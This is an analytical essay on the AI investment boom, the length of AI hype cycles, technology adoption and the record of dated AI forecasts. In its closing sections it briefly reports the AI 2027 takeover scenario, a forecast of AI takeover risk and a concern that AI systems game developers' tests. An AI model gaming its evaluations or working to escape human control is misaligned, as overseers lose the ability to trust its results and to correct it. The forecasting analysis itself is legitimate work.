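Sceptics point to how much the data centres have to earn. Ma cites a Gartner calculation that their owners need $8.5 trillion in total revenue through 2030 to cover capital spending, financing and a 12% return. At their latest rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year, though OpenAI's revenue has just stalled. If their combined revenue doubled every year, they would take in about $3.5 trillion from 2027 to 2030; if it tripled every year, they would take in about $14 trillion. The comparison is rough, since other companies also sell AI and the two laboratories keep part of what they earn, but it shows that the investment pays off only if revenue grows extremely fast for several more years.

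Debt makes slower growth more dangerous. Global Rift cites an estimate by the bond investor PIMCO that capital spending will use up about 94% of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. Over the past year, Amazon's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure, and it could not cancel about 80% of the computing contracts it had disclosed by September. A company that owes such sums may fail even if its revenue doubles, if it had planned for revenue to triple.

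Optimists can reply that the headline losses exaggerate the problem. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a charge on financial instruments, which grows as the company becomes more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million. Google Cloud's operating income roughly tripled in a year to $11.1 billion, so at least one large seller of AI computing makes a healthy profit. However, some of Google Cloud's revenue is circular, because Google has invested in Anthropic, which has promised to spend about $111 billion on Google's computing.

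Optimists have also been right, at least since 2022. Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist whom Ma quotes, asked how many canaries people had "killed in the coal mine" by treating every sign of weakness as the end of the boom. This is a fair criticism of commentators, but weak evidence that the boom will last, because people usually give many false warnings before a bubble bursts. Ma notes that traders' persistence could be a sign of a bubble.

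Others see a healthy correction. In the Chinese commentary *AI产业进入2.0阶段，不要说泡沫更应该是调整*, 开森观察 (2026) argues that a bursting bubble would mean investors had stopped believing in the technology, whereas they are now only asking when it will pay. The distinction is doubtful, because internet shares crashed even though internet use kept growing. Stringham (2026) compares AI with the internet more carefully in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, noting that investors in 1996 overvalued some parts of the internet and undervalued others.

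The same is probably true of AI. The revenue figures show that demand is real, but they cannot justify every company's share price. Investors disagree widely. When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, they opened 34% above the $83 offer price and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, but the shares lost most of the gain within hours (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). A fall in AI shares would also hurt people who never chose to bet on AI. Barclays expects AI to produce three-quarters of profit growth at large American companies in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays*).

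### Self-driving cars, years late

Self-driving cars show that a technology can reach the public even after it misses its promised date and loses most of its backers. In October 2020, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix. Its fleet was tiny compared with the million robotaxis Musk had promised for that year. By September 2026, the service had reached 14 American cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

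Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter. Waymo's remote staff had to help a car about four times per 100 rides. A car that sometimes needs remote help falls short of the complete autonomy Musk promised, but most passengers are unlikely to mind.

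The driverless taxi business has taken even longer to develop. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division containing Waymo and several other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. People who concluded in 2020 that driverless taxis would never work were wrong, as were investors who expected to profit from Uber's, Ford's or General Motors' version. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in 2024.

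Unlike the self-driving projects of 2018, today's AI companies already have large revenues, so a disappointment would more likely mean poor returns than a missing product. But being late could be just as costly. Alphabet could wait for Waymo because its search business covered the losses. Companies that borrowed to build data centres have to start repaying the money on a fixed date, whether or not the revenue has arrived.

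## Whether the waves of enthusiasm are getting shorter

AI stayed out of favour for years after the expert-systems boom collapsed, whereas most bouts of doubt since 2023 have passed within months, so the waves may be getting shorter. *Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) assumes that technology hype cycles have accelerated in recent decades. Testing this for AI would require three figures for every wave, all from the same indicator: the time from peak to trough, the size of the fall, and the time until full recovery.

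Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether the waves are getting shorter. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* comes closest, by putting 16 published charts of AI's summers and winters on one scale from −10 to +10. But it stretches every chart to fill the scale, so a winter that cut funding by 20% can look as deep as one that cut it by 80%. None of the charts includes the semantic web boom of the 2000s, so the number of waves also depends on what counts as AI. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, describes early success giving way to criticism and stagnation every 30 years since 1958. Waves of equal length would contradict the claim that they are getting shorter, but two intervals are too few to establish a cycle.

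### The dated episodes

The table lists the episodes that have usable dates. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the conference dates. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measures the share of New York Times articles that discussed AI each year from 1986 to 2016.

| Episode | Indicator | Peak to trough | Size of fall | Peak to recovery |
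|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | Mentions of AI in English books | No fall, but growth stalled | – | Growing again by 1970 |
| 1970s | Membership of the main American AI group | No fall | – | – |
| Second winter | New York Times coverage | About 8 years, to 1995 | No figure | More than 20 years |
| Second winter | Attendance at AI conferences | About 13 years, 1986 to 1999 | No figure, but "sharply" | About 25 years |
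| Second winter | Mentions of AI in English books | More than 20 years | More than two-thirds | Still falling in 2010 |
| June 2024 | Nvidia's share price | About 7 weeks | 27% | 4 months |
| January 2025 | Nvidia's share price | Days | 17% in one day | About 4 weeks, for nearly all of it |
| Autumn 2026 | Nvidia's share price | Not yet clear | 16% in six trading days | Not by 4 December |

Three of the rows cover the same winter, yet the time from peak to trough ranges from eight years to more than twenty. Someone who measured one winter in books and the next in newspapers could therefore find a large shortening where there was none. Nvidia's share price cannot be compared with any of the older rows, because the company went public in 1999.

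There are also too few waves to reveal a trend. If the length of waves varied at random, three waves would run from longest to shortest one time in six, and four waves one time in 24. A run of shortening waves would therefore need at least four waves to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. AI has had two winters at most, and by the usual dates both lasted six years.

The booms have not steadily shortened either. By the usual dates, the first lasted 18 years and the second seven, while the current one has lasted 14 years since the ImageNet result of 2012. The short bouts of doubt since 2024 also show no trend towards shortening, because the one that began in August 2025 has been the longest so far.

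### Finer records and unfinished waves

Recent dips are visible partly because people now record data much more often. Suppose a share price falls steadily from 100 to 73 over two months, climbs back over the next two and stays at 100 for the rest of the year. Its average for the year is 95.5, so a 27% fall appears as only 4.5% in yearly figures. Attendance figures for a yearly conference would show any fall and recovery as taking at least two years. If enthusiasm for expert systems collapsed for a month in 1985 and then came back, none of the older indicators would show it.

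Short waves of enthusiasm existed before social media. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* quotes a 1996 review warning that companies that didn't invest in software agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, the review's author co-wrote an article conceding that expectations had been too high. Most histories of AI leave this episode out, probably because it was brief.

Comparing only completed waves also makes the latest ones look short, because a long recent wave would not have ended yet. A fall that began in June 2024, for example, can have lasted two and a half years at most. The same comparison in 1990 would have left out the second AI winter, which was still under way.

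The winters also differed in kind from the recent dips. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that past busts hit research funding as well as commercial investment. In autumn 2025, by contrast, what people said about AI changed, but there was little sign of a change in their behaviour. Fortune (2025) found "a few autumnal signs" of a winter while investment in data centres was soaring. Around the same time, one of the two conferences that had dominated the field in the 1980s received almost 29,000 submissions, according to *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* in Communications of the ACM.

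Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* says AI technologies are moving through the cycle quickly, partly because of heavy investment, and places generative AI past its peak. But Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez tested for such a decline in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom* and did not find one. According to Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?*, they looked at venture capital, new start-ups, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. Website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, which they suspected was partly due to university holidays. If generative AI never entered a trough, it is not an example of a technology passing through one unusually fast.

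A better test would extend Fast and Horvitz's count of New York Times articles to every month from 1956 to 2026, which is feasible because the newspaper has covered AI since the 1950s. It would apply one rule throughout, for example that a wave ends when the twelve-month average has fallen by a third. The count should measure both the amount of coverage and its tone. Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic articles as pessimistic ones over their 30-year period, with no clear shift in the balance when coverage surged after 2009. In the Times, the second AI winter was mostly a loss of interest, which a measure of tone alone could miss.

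### Briefer peaks of public attention

There is much better evidence that attention in general moves faster. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used 43 billion tweets to measure how long hashtags stayed on an hourly list of the 50 most used on Twitter. The number of different hashtags that made the list rose from 25,031 in 2013 to 36,703 in 2016, so the average hashtag spent about a third less time on it.

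They then measured how steeply topics rise and fall, using the percentage change from one period to the next so that growth in the number of users would not distort the comparison.

| Source | What they counted | Period covered | Steeper rises and falls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Uses of hashtags per day | 2013–2016 | Yes |
| Books | Uses of common phrases per year | 100 years | Yes |
| Films | American ticket sales per cinema per week | 40 years | Yes |
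| Google | Searches per week | 2010–2018 | Yes |
| Reddit | Comments per day | 2010–2015 | Yes |
| Physics papers | Citations per month | 25 years | Hardly |
| Wikipedia | Page visits per day | 2012–2017 | Hardly |

They explain this with a model in which people imitate one another in taking up a topic, tire of it as they see more of it, and move on to competing topics. With only one topic, the height of the peak depends on how fast people produce content relative to how fast they consume it, and the length of the peak is inversely proportional to the rate of production. If both rates rise by a third, the peak is just as high but lasts three-quarters as long. In the full model, raising both rates by a third was enough to reproduce the change on Twitter between 2013 and 2016.

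The pattern appears in so many kinds of data that it is probably real, but it applies to single topics. GPT-5 and DeepSeek are topics, while AI is a broader subject that keeps producing new ones. If each AI story holds attention for two weeks instead of four but twice as many stories appear, AI as a whole gets as much attention as before. The researchers also cautioned, in a statement published by Bernstein Network, that their data show a narrowing only of collective attention, so individuals may still concentrate as well as ever.

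### Whether people adopt technologies faster

Another common argument is that new products now spread faster, so disappointment should also come sooner. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* tested the first claim on 31 electrical household goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. It measured how long a product took to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual share of households. The estimate was 13.8 years for a product that reached 5% of households in 1946 and 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980.

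Adoption became about 2% faster each year, but no trend remained once the study allowed for purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale. Households with more money buy new appliances sooner, so adoption can speed up even if people have not become more eager for novelty and technology itself is not advancing faster.

The choice of products to compare matters as much as the statistics. A popular chart shows that the telephone took decades to reach half of American households, while the mobile phone took only a few years. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) objects that the first telephone owners had hardly anyone to call, whereas the first mobile phones could call every existing telephone. It suggests comparing three media technologies that each started from nothing.

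| Product | From 10% to 25% of US households | From 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The personal computer took twice as long to spread as radio. Reaction Wheel argues that adoption speeds up within each era of technology and then slows again when the next begins. The first electrical goods spread slowly because few homes had electricity, and later ones spread quickly. Computers then spread slowly because they were unfamiliar. By this account, ChatGPT spread fast because it was free and people already knew how to type into a box.

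*New Product Diffusion Acceleration* nevertheless lists the personal computer among the products that spread faster than average. It may disagree with Reaction Wheel because the two measure growth up to different levels of ownership. If a model with data up to 1996 assumes that 40% of households will eventually own a computer, it measures growth until ownership reaches 36%, which is 90% of that share, while Reaction Wheel measures it until 75%. Our World in Data's adoption figures have a similar problem. For television, they count the households that own one, but for the internet they count those with access, which a household can have without buying anything new.

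International studies measure the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) explains the method with telephones. Graphs of the number of lines relative to the size of the economy have similar shapes across countries, and how far one country's curve trails another's gives the difference in delay. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average delay of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *How do new technologies diffuse* found 41 years for 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones.

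Adding recent inventions can pull the average down even if technologies are not arriving any faster, because a technology invented in 1990 cannot yet have taken 47 years to arrive anywhere. The six-year difference therefore does not establish an acceleration. The same bias makes recent waves of enthusiasm look short.

### A singularity on a Tuesday in 2034

The most direct attempt to find acceleration in excitement about AI is a half-joking blog post with a countdown clock. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted a hyperbola to each of five series:

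- scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge
- the amount of text a dollar buys from AI models
- the gaps between releases of leading models
- the number of papers on "emergent" AI behaviour posted to arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, over the previous twelve months
- the share of code written by the AI tool Copilot

The formula was x = k/(T − t) + c, where T is again the date of the pole and k and c are fitted separately for each series. Pedersen tried many values of T for each series to find the best fit. In four of them, the fit kept improving as T moved further into the future, which means that a straight line suited the data better than a pole. Only the count of "emergent" papers had a best-fitting date, which was in 2034. Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them is growing at an accelerating rate.

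We can learn very little about machines from the four straight lines. The best models were already near the ceiling on MMLU, at about 90%. The Copilot series has only two points, so every possible T fits it perfectly. For example, if the tool's share of code were 30% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, T = 2034 would fit exactly with k = 495 and c = −15, and so would T = 2064 with k = 7,995 and c = −165. Pedersen acknowledges both problems.

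Pedersen used logarithms for the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line means exponential growth. The gaps between releases are harder to interpret. If they shrank linearly from twelve months to nine, six and three, the next gap would be zero and the number of releases per year would be infinite. Pedersen reversed this series so that shorter gaps scored higher, and depending on how that was done, a straight line could hide a pole, a point at which the release rate becomes infinite.

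The one series that did curve has a more serious problem. Pedersen never compared hyperbolas with an exponential, only with one another and with straight lines. The table shows how easily an exponential passes this test.

| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbola with a pole in year 5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 |

A quantity that doubles every year never becomes infinite, but a hyperbola still fits it far better than any straight line. The date at which the best-fitting hyperbola becomes infinite therefore shows only that the count of papers curved upward. Epoch AI's study of capabilities avoided this mistake by testing several kinds of curve on later data.

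Some of the upward curve may also have come from growth in arXiv as a whole, because Pedersen counted papers without dividing by the total posted there. Suppose the share of papers about emergence rises from 1% to 2%, 3% and 4% in successive years, while the total rises from 20,000 to 22,000, 28,000 and 40,000. The count then runs 200, 440, 840 and 1,600, which curves sharply upward even though the share grows by the same amount each year. Using the share instead of the count would have removed this problem.

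Even a perfect fit would not have helped the shortening claim, because a series that has only risen contains no falls to measure.

### Three explanations for short dips

The recent dips were short, though there is no evidence that waves in general are getting shorter. One possible explanation is that faster media makes people tire of every topic sooner, including stories about AI's failure.

A second explanation is that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could keep buying chips through several months of bad press because their other businesses are so profitable, whereas the expert-system start-ups of the 1980s depended on selling their product. But heavy spending may postpone a fall without preventing it. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which demand attracts investment, investment raises supply, and supply uses up demand. When investment is too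 high, the market swings between boom and bust, and when many related technologies stimulate one another, the swings become chaotic. The model reproduced the pattern of trading in NFTs, a kind of digital collectible, but they did not fit it to AI's winters. If AI behaves this way, its waves have no regular length, and a few short ones in a row are weak evidence that they are getting shorter.

The third explanation is that new results arrive before doubt becomes established. Esade reports that web traffic recovered from the 2023 dip after companies released better models, and suggests that constant improvement keeps resetting expectations. OpenAI's o3 ended the doubts of November 2024, and better coding models ended those of August 2025. But such matches are easy to find. If a notable model comes out every month, half of all dates fall within about two weeks after a release, so doubts would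 often end soon after a release even if it did not change anyone's mind.

To separate the three, one would have to see what happens when either money or results run short while the other continues.

| Main cause of short dips | Plenty of money, but no notable results for a year | Plenty of notable results, but little money |
|---|---|---|
| Faster media | Doubt fades quickly | Doubt fades quickly |
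| Money that can wait | Doubt fades quickly | Doubt lasts |
| New results | Doubt lasts | Doubt fades quickly |

Self-driving cars after 2018 came close to the first situation. Rich companies kept funding them for several years while progress was slow, and doubt lasted until driverless taxis spread to more cities. This counts against faster media as the main cause, since Twitter was already speeding up the media before 2018. The explanation from new results fits best.

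Autumn 2026 looks more like the second situation. AI systems proved one famous conjecture after another, and new models set records, but borrowing became more expensive and investors stayed nervous. New results may therefore reassure investors about what AI can do but not about whether it will be profitable. The evidence is still weak, because credit is more expensive but not scarce, and the scandal at Nvidia would have hurt its shares anyway. If credit tightens further in 2027 while the models keep improving, the length of the next dip will be much stronger evidence.

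## How dated predictions of machine intelligence have fared

Predictions about AI are easier to check when they include a date. The best-known forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s far overestimated how quickly AI would progress, while most forecasters since 2022 have underestimated it.

### The famous forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950: a computer passes for human with 30% of questioners | 2000 | Late, by 2025 |
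| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Late, 1997 |
| Same lecture: a computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Late, between 1996 and 2026 |
| Same lecture: critics admire a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed test |
| Same lecture: most theories in psychology become computer programs | 1967 | Failed |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Failed |
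| I. J. Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | Failed |
| Minsky, 1970 (he denied it): a machine as intelligent as an average person | 1978 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Depends on the test |
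| Kurzweil: people multiply their intelligence a billionfold | 2045 | Open |

Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions. They expected a computer to be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition", but it took 40 years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov. They also expected a computer to "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". A program settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra, in 1996, but the clearest cases are the proofs of 2026, which came almost sixty years after the predicted date.

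In an email exchange about the chess forecast (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons. He had a point about chess and theorems, which computers did eventually master, but a ten-year forecast that takes forty years to come true is useless to anyone who planned around it.

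Herbert Simon's most quoted prediction is that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the deadline as 1985, which fits the usual date of 1965 for the remark. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and notes that Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as work on rough ground or face to face with customers. That caveat moderates his economic forecast more than his technical one, which failed whether he made it in 1960 or 1965.

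Minsky may never have made the forecast people most often hold against him. In the Life magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it at once and later called the quotation made up. He said he had agreed with John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years.

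There are good reasons to doubt the article. It misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach described following the robot down a corridor, but one of its builders said that nobody had demonstrated it to Darrach. Still, Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's range before 1981, and Minsky certainly published the optimistic forecast of 1967. Minsky's denial therefore removes only the most extreme date from the record of his optimism.

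Good revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. The wait he predicted therefore grew from 16 years in 1962 to about 24 in 1970.

Vinge's window closes at the end of 2030. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast may already have come true, depending on the rules of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. But Kurzweil's bet on the 2029 date, with the entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, requires two-hour interviews. His 2045 forecast of a billionfold increase in intelligence cannot be checked, because there is no unit of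 intelligence.

Famous forecasts also make the field look more wrong than it was, since people remember the boldest ones. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists reported by Muehlhauser, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years. The largest group, 42%, correctly expected them to take more than 50 years. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, none closely connected with expert systems. The second AI winter therefore followed broken commercial promises more than failed forecasts of thinking machines.

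### The study of 95 predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to look beyond the famous cases. They started with 257 predictions about AI since 1950, collected by researchers at the Singularity Institute, and kept the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year to which the forecaster assigned a 50% chance. If a forecaster predicted only partial AI or only superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

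The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away, which accounted for 21 of 62 predictions by experts (34%) and 13 of 33 by journalists, writers and other amateurs (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread similarly. Experts often disagreed with one another by fifty years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala's data contradict the popular explanation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The writer Kevin Kelly named this idea the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, and if true it would support critics who call the singularity a religious hope. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The test does not rule out a weaker tendency to choose dates at any point within one's own lifetime.

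The cluster at about twenty years is weak evidence that forecasters always put AI twenty years away. In a later version of the collection, with 65 forecasts, Muehlhauser found that 23 came from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012 and 18 from a close circle of futurists. Forecasts made by friends in the same year may reflect a single shared opinion, and the same cluster would have to appear separately in each decade to show a lasting pattern. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker still, because there are only 15 of them, and a fifty-year forecast made in 1990 could not have failed by 2012.

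The disagreement among experts is the stronger finding. If one expert predicts 2020 and another 2070, at least one is badly wrong, however the researchers chose their sample. Armstrong and Sotala blame a lack of feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts AI in 25 years may retire before anyone can check.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis. They thought a proof was probably not close because the problem was so old, but one came fourteen years later with AI's help.

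In 2025, experts were still cautious about how soon AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 specialists. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. This happened in 2026. The forecast was not strictly wrong, but anyone who expected the event within about a year would have given a higher probability.

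The clearest evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI progress comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to events that later occurred.

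| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One wrong belief about the pace of language models could have produced all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters were not generally cautious about technology, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

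AI researchers have moved their predicted dates earlier too. In large surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was about 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, then 2047 in 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus went from about fifty years away to about five. But the answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey, the median date for the full automation of work was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Delays in putting machines to use seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

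The errors have also differed by type of task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts of particular milestones with the dates AI reached them. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years earlier than forecast. Forecasters also expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but it had not done so when the article appeared.

Some forecasts have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 forecasters, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at everything by 2030. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming test and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity test. Their largest error was on the combined revenue of three leading AI companies, which they expected to reach $16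 billion a year by the end of 2025 but which reached $30.4 billion.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Advances they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. That is a much smaller error than Simon's thirty years, though partly because the forecasts covered such short periods. Executives who promised driverless cars have been years late.

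### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical forecasts in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to models that reason in writing and then to agents. Most of the essay's political and cultural forecasts did not hold up.

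The scenario was never a firm prediction of 2027. Epoch AI notes that Lifland's own median date for human-level AI was around 2031 at one point. The published dates then became later, then earlier again.

| When | Whose forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | AI takes over AI research | 2027 |
| Late 2025 | Kokotajlo | Human-level AI | Around 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
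| November 2026 | Kokotajlo, Lifland and four others | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the table shows the direction of the changes better than their size. The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute the return to 2027 mainly to METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance.

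Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. Most simple extrapolations pointed to the second half of 2027, and one to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use figures from METR or Anthropic. The February date also depends on the few simulations that happened to match the speed-up, and the team could not say with confidence why the rest were wrong. If the true speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3-fold, which METR would not have found surprising, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold and much of the reason for the change would disappear.

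The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. If a pause came in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appeared, the forecast would not have failed.

### Learning, mood and a good record

Forecasters can reasonably change their dates, even by a lot, if the new evidence is both surprising and reliable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is about to speed up its own development. They see a 40% chance of a report like METR's if that is true and a 4% chance if it is false. After reading the report, they should raise their estimate to 81%. If they think there is an even chance that the report is mistaken and tells them nothing, they should raise it only to about 56%.

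Forecasters who use evidence well cannot predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that they keep reacting too little to new evidence. Surveys of AI researchers may show this kind of underreaction. The median forecast barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved enormously, and then moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT became famous. GPT-4 also appeared that year and provided new evidence, but some respondents were probably catching up with progress they had not noticed.

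The *AI 2027* group does better on this test. Its forecasts moved in both directions, and METR's finding was a surprise given the probability the group had already published. The changes look more like responses to evidence than shifts in mood, though the group may have read too much into one partly redacted report.

A good record needs many forecasts, each with a probability and a rule for deciding the outcome. One common score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad scores 0.95, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Forecasters should also be expected to beat a simple extension of the trend, and many in the 2022 tournament did not.

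People have begun to check dated predictions in public. *Hurtling through 2026* goes through predictions for that year one by one. It counts a prediction about AI solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad as met, because several AI systems got perfect scores, and others as not yet met. But skill at short-run predictions may not carry over to larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

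In November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. The forecast has a deadline of November 2029, but "high" could mean 20% or 70%. If no takeover happens, a 20% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.04 and a 70% forecast would get 0.49, where lower is better. If a takeover does happen, nobody may be left to score the forecast. Christiano also worries that AI systems are learning to game the tests that developers use to grade them, so he could forecast how often developers will catch them doing so in 2027.
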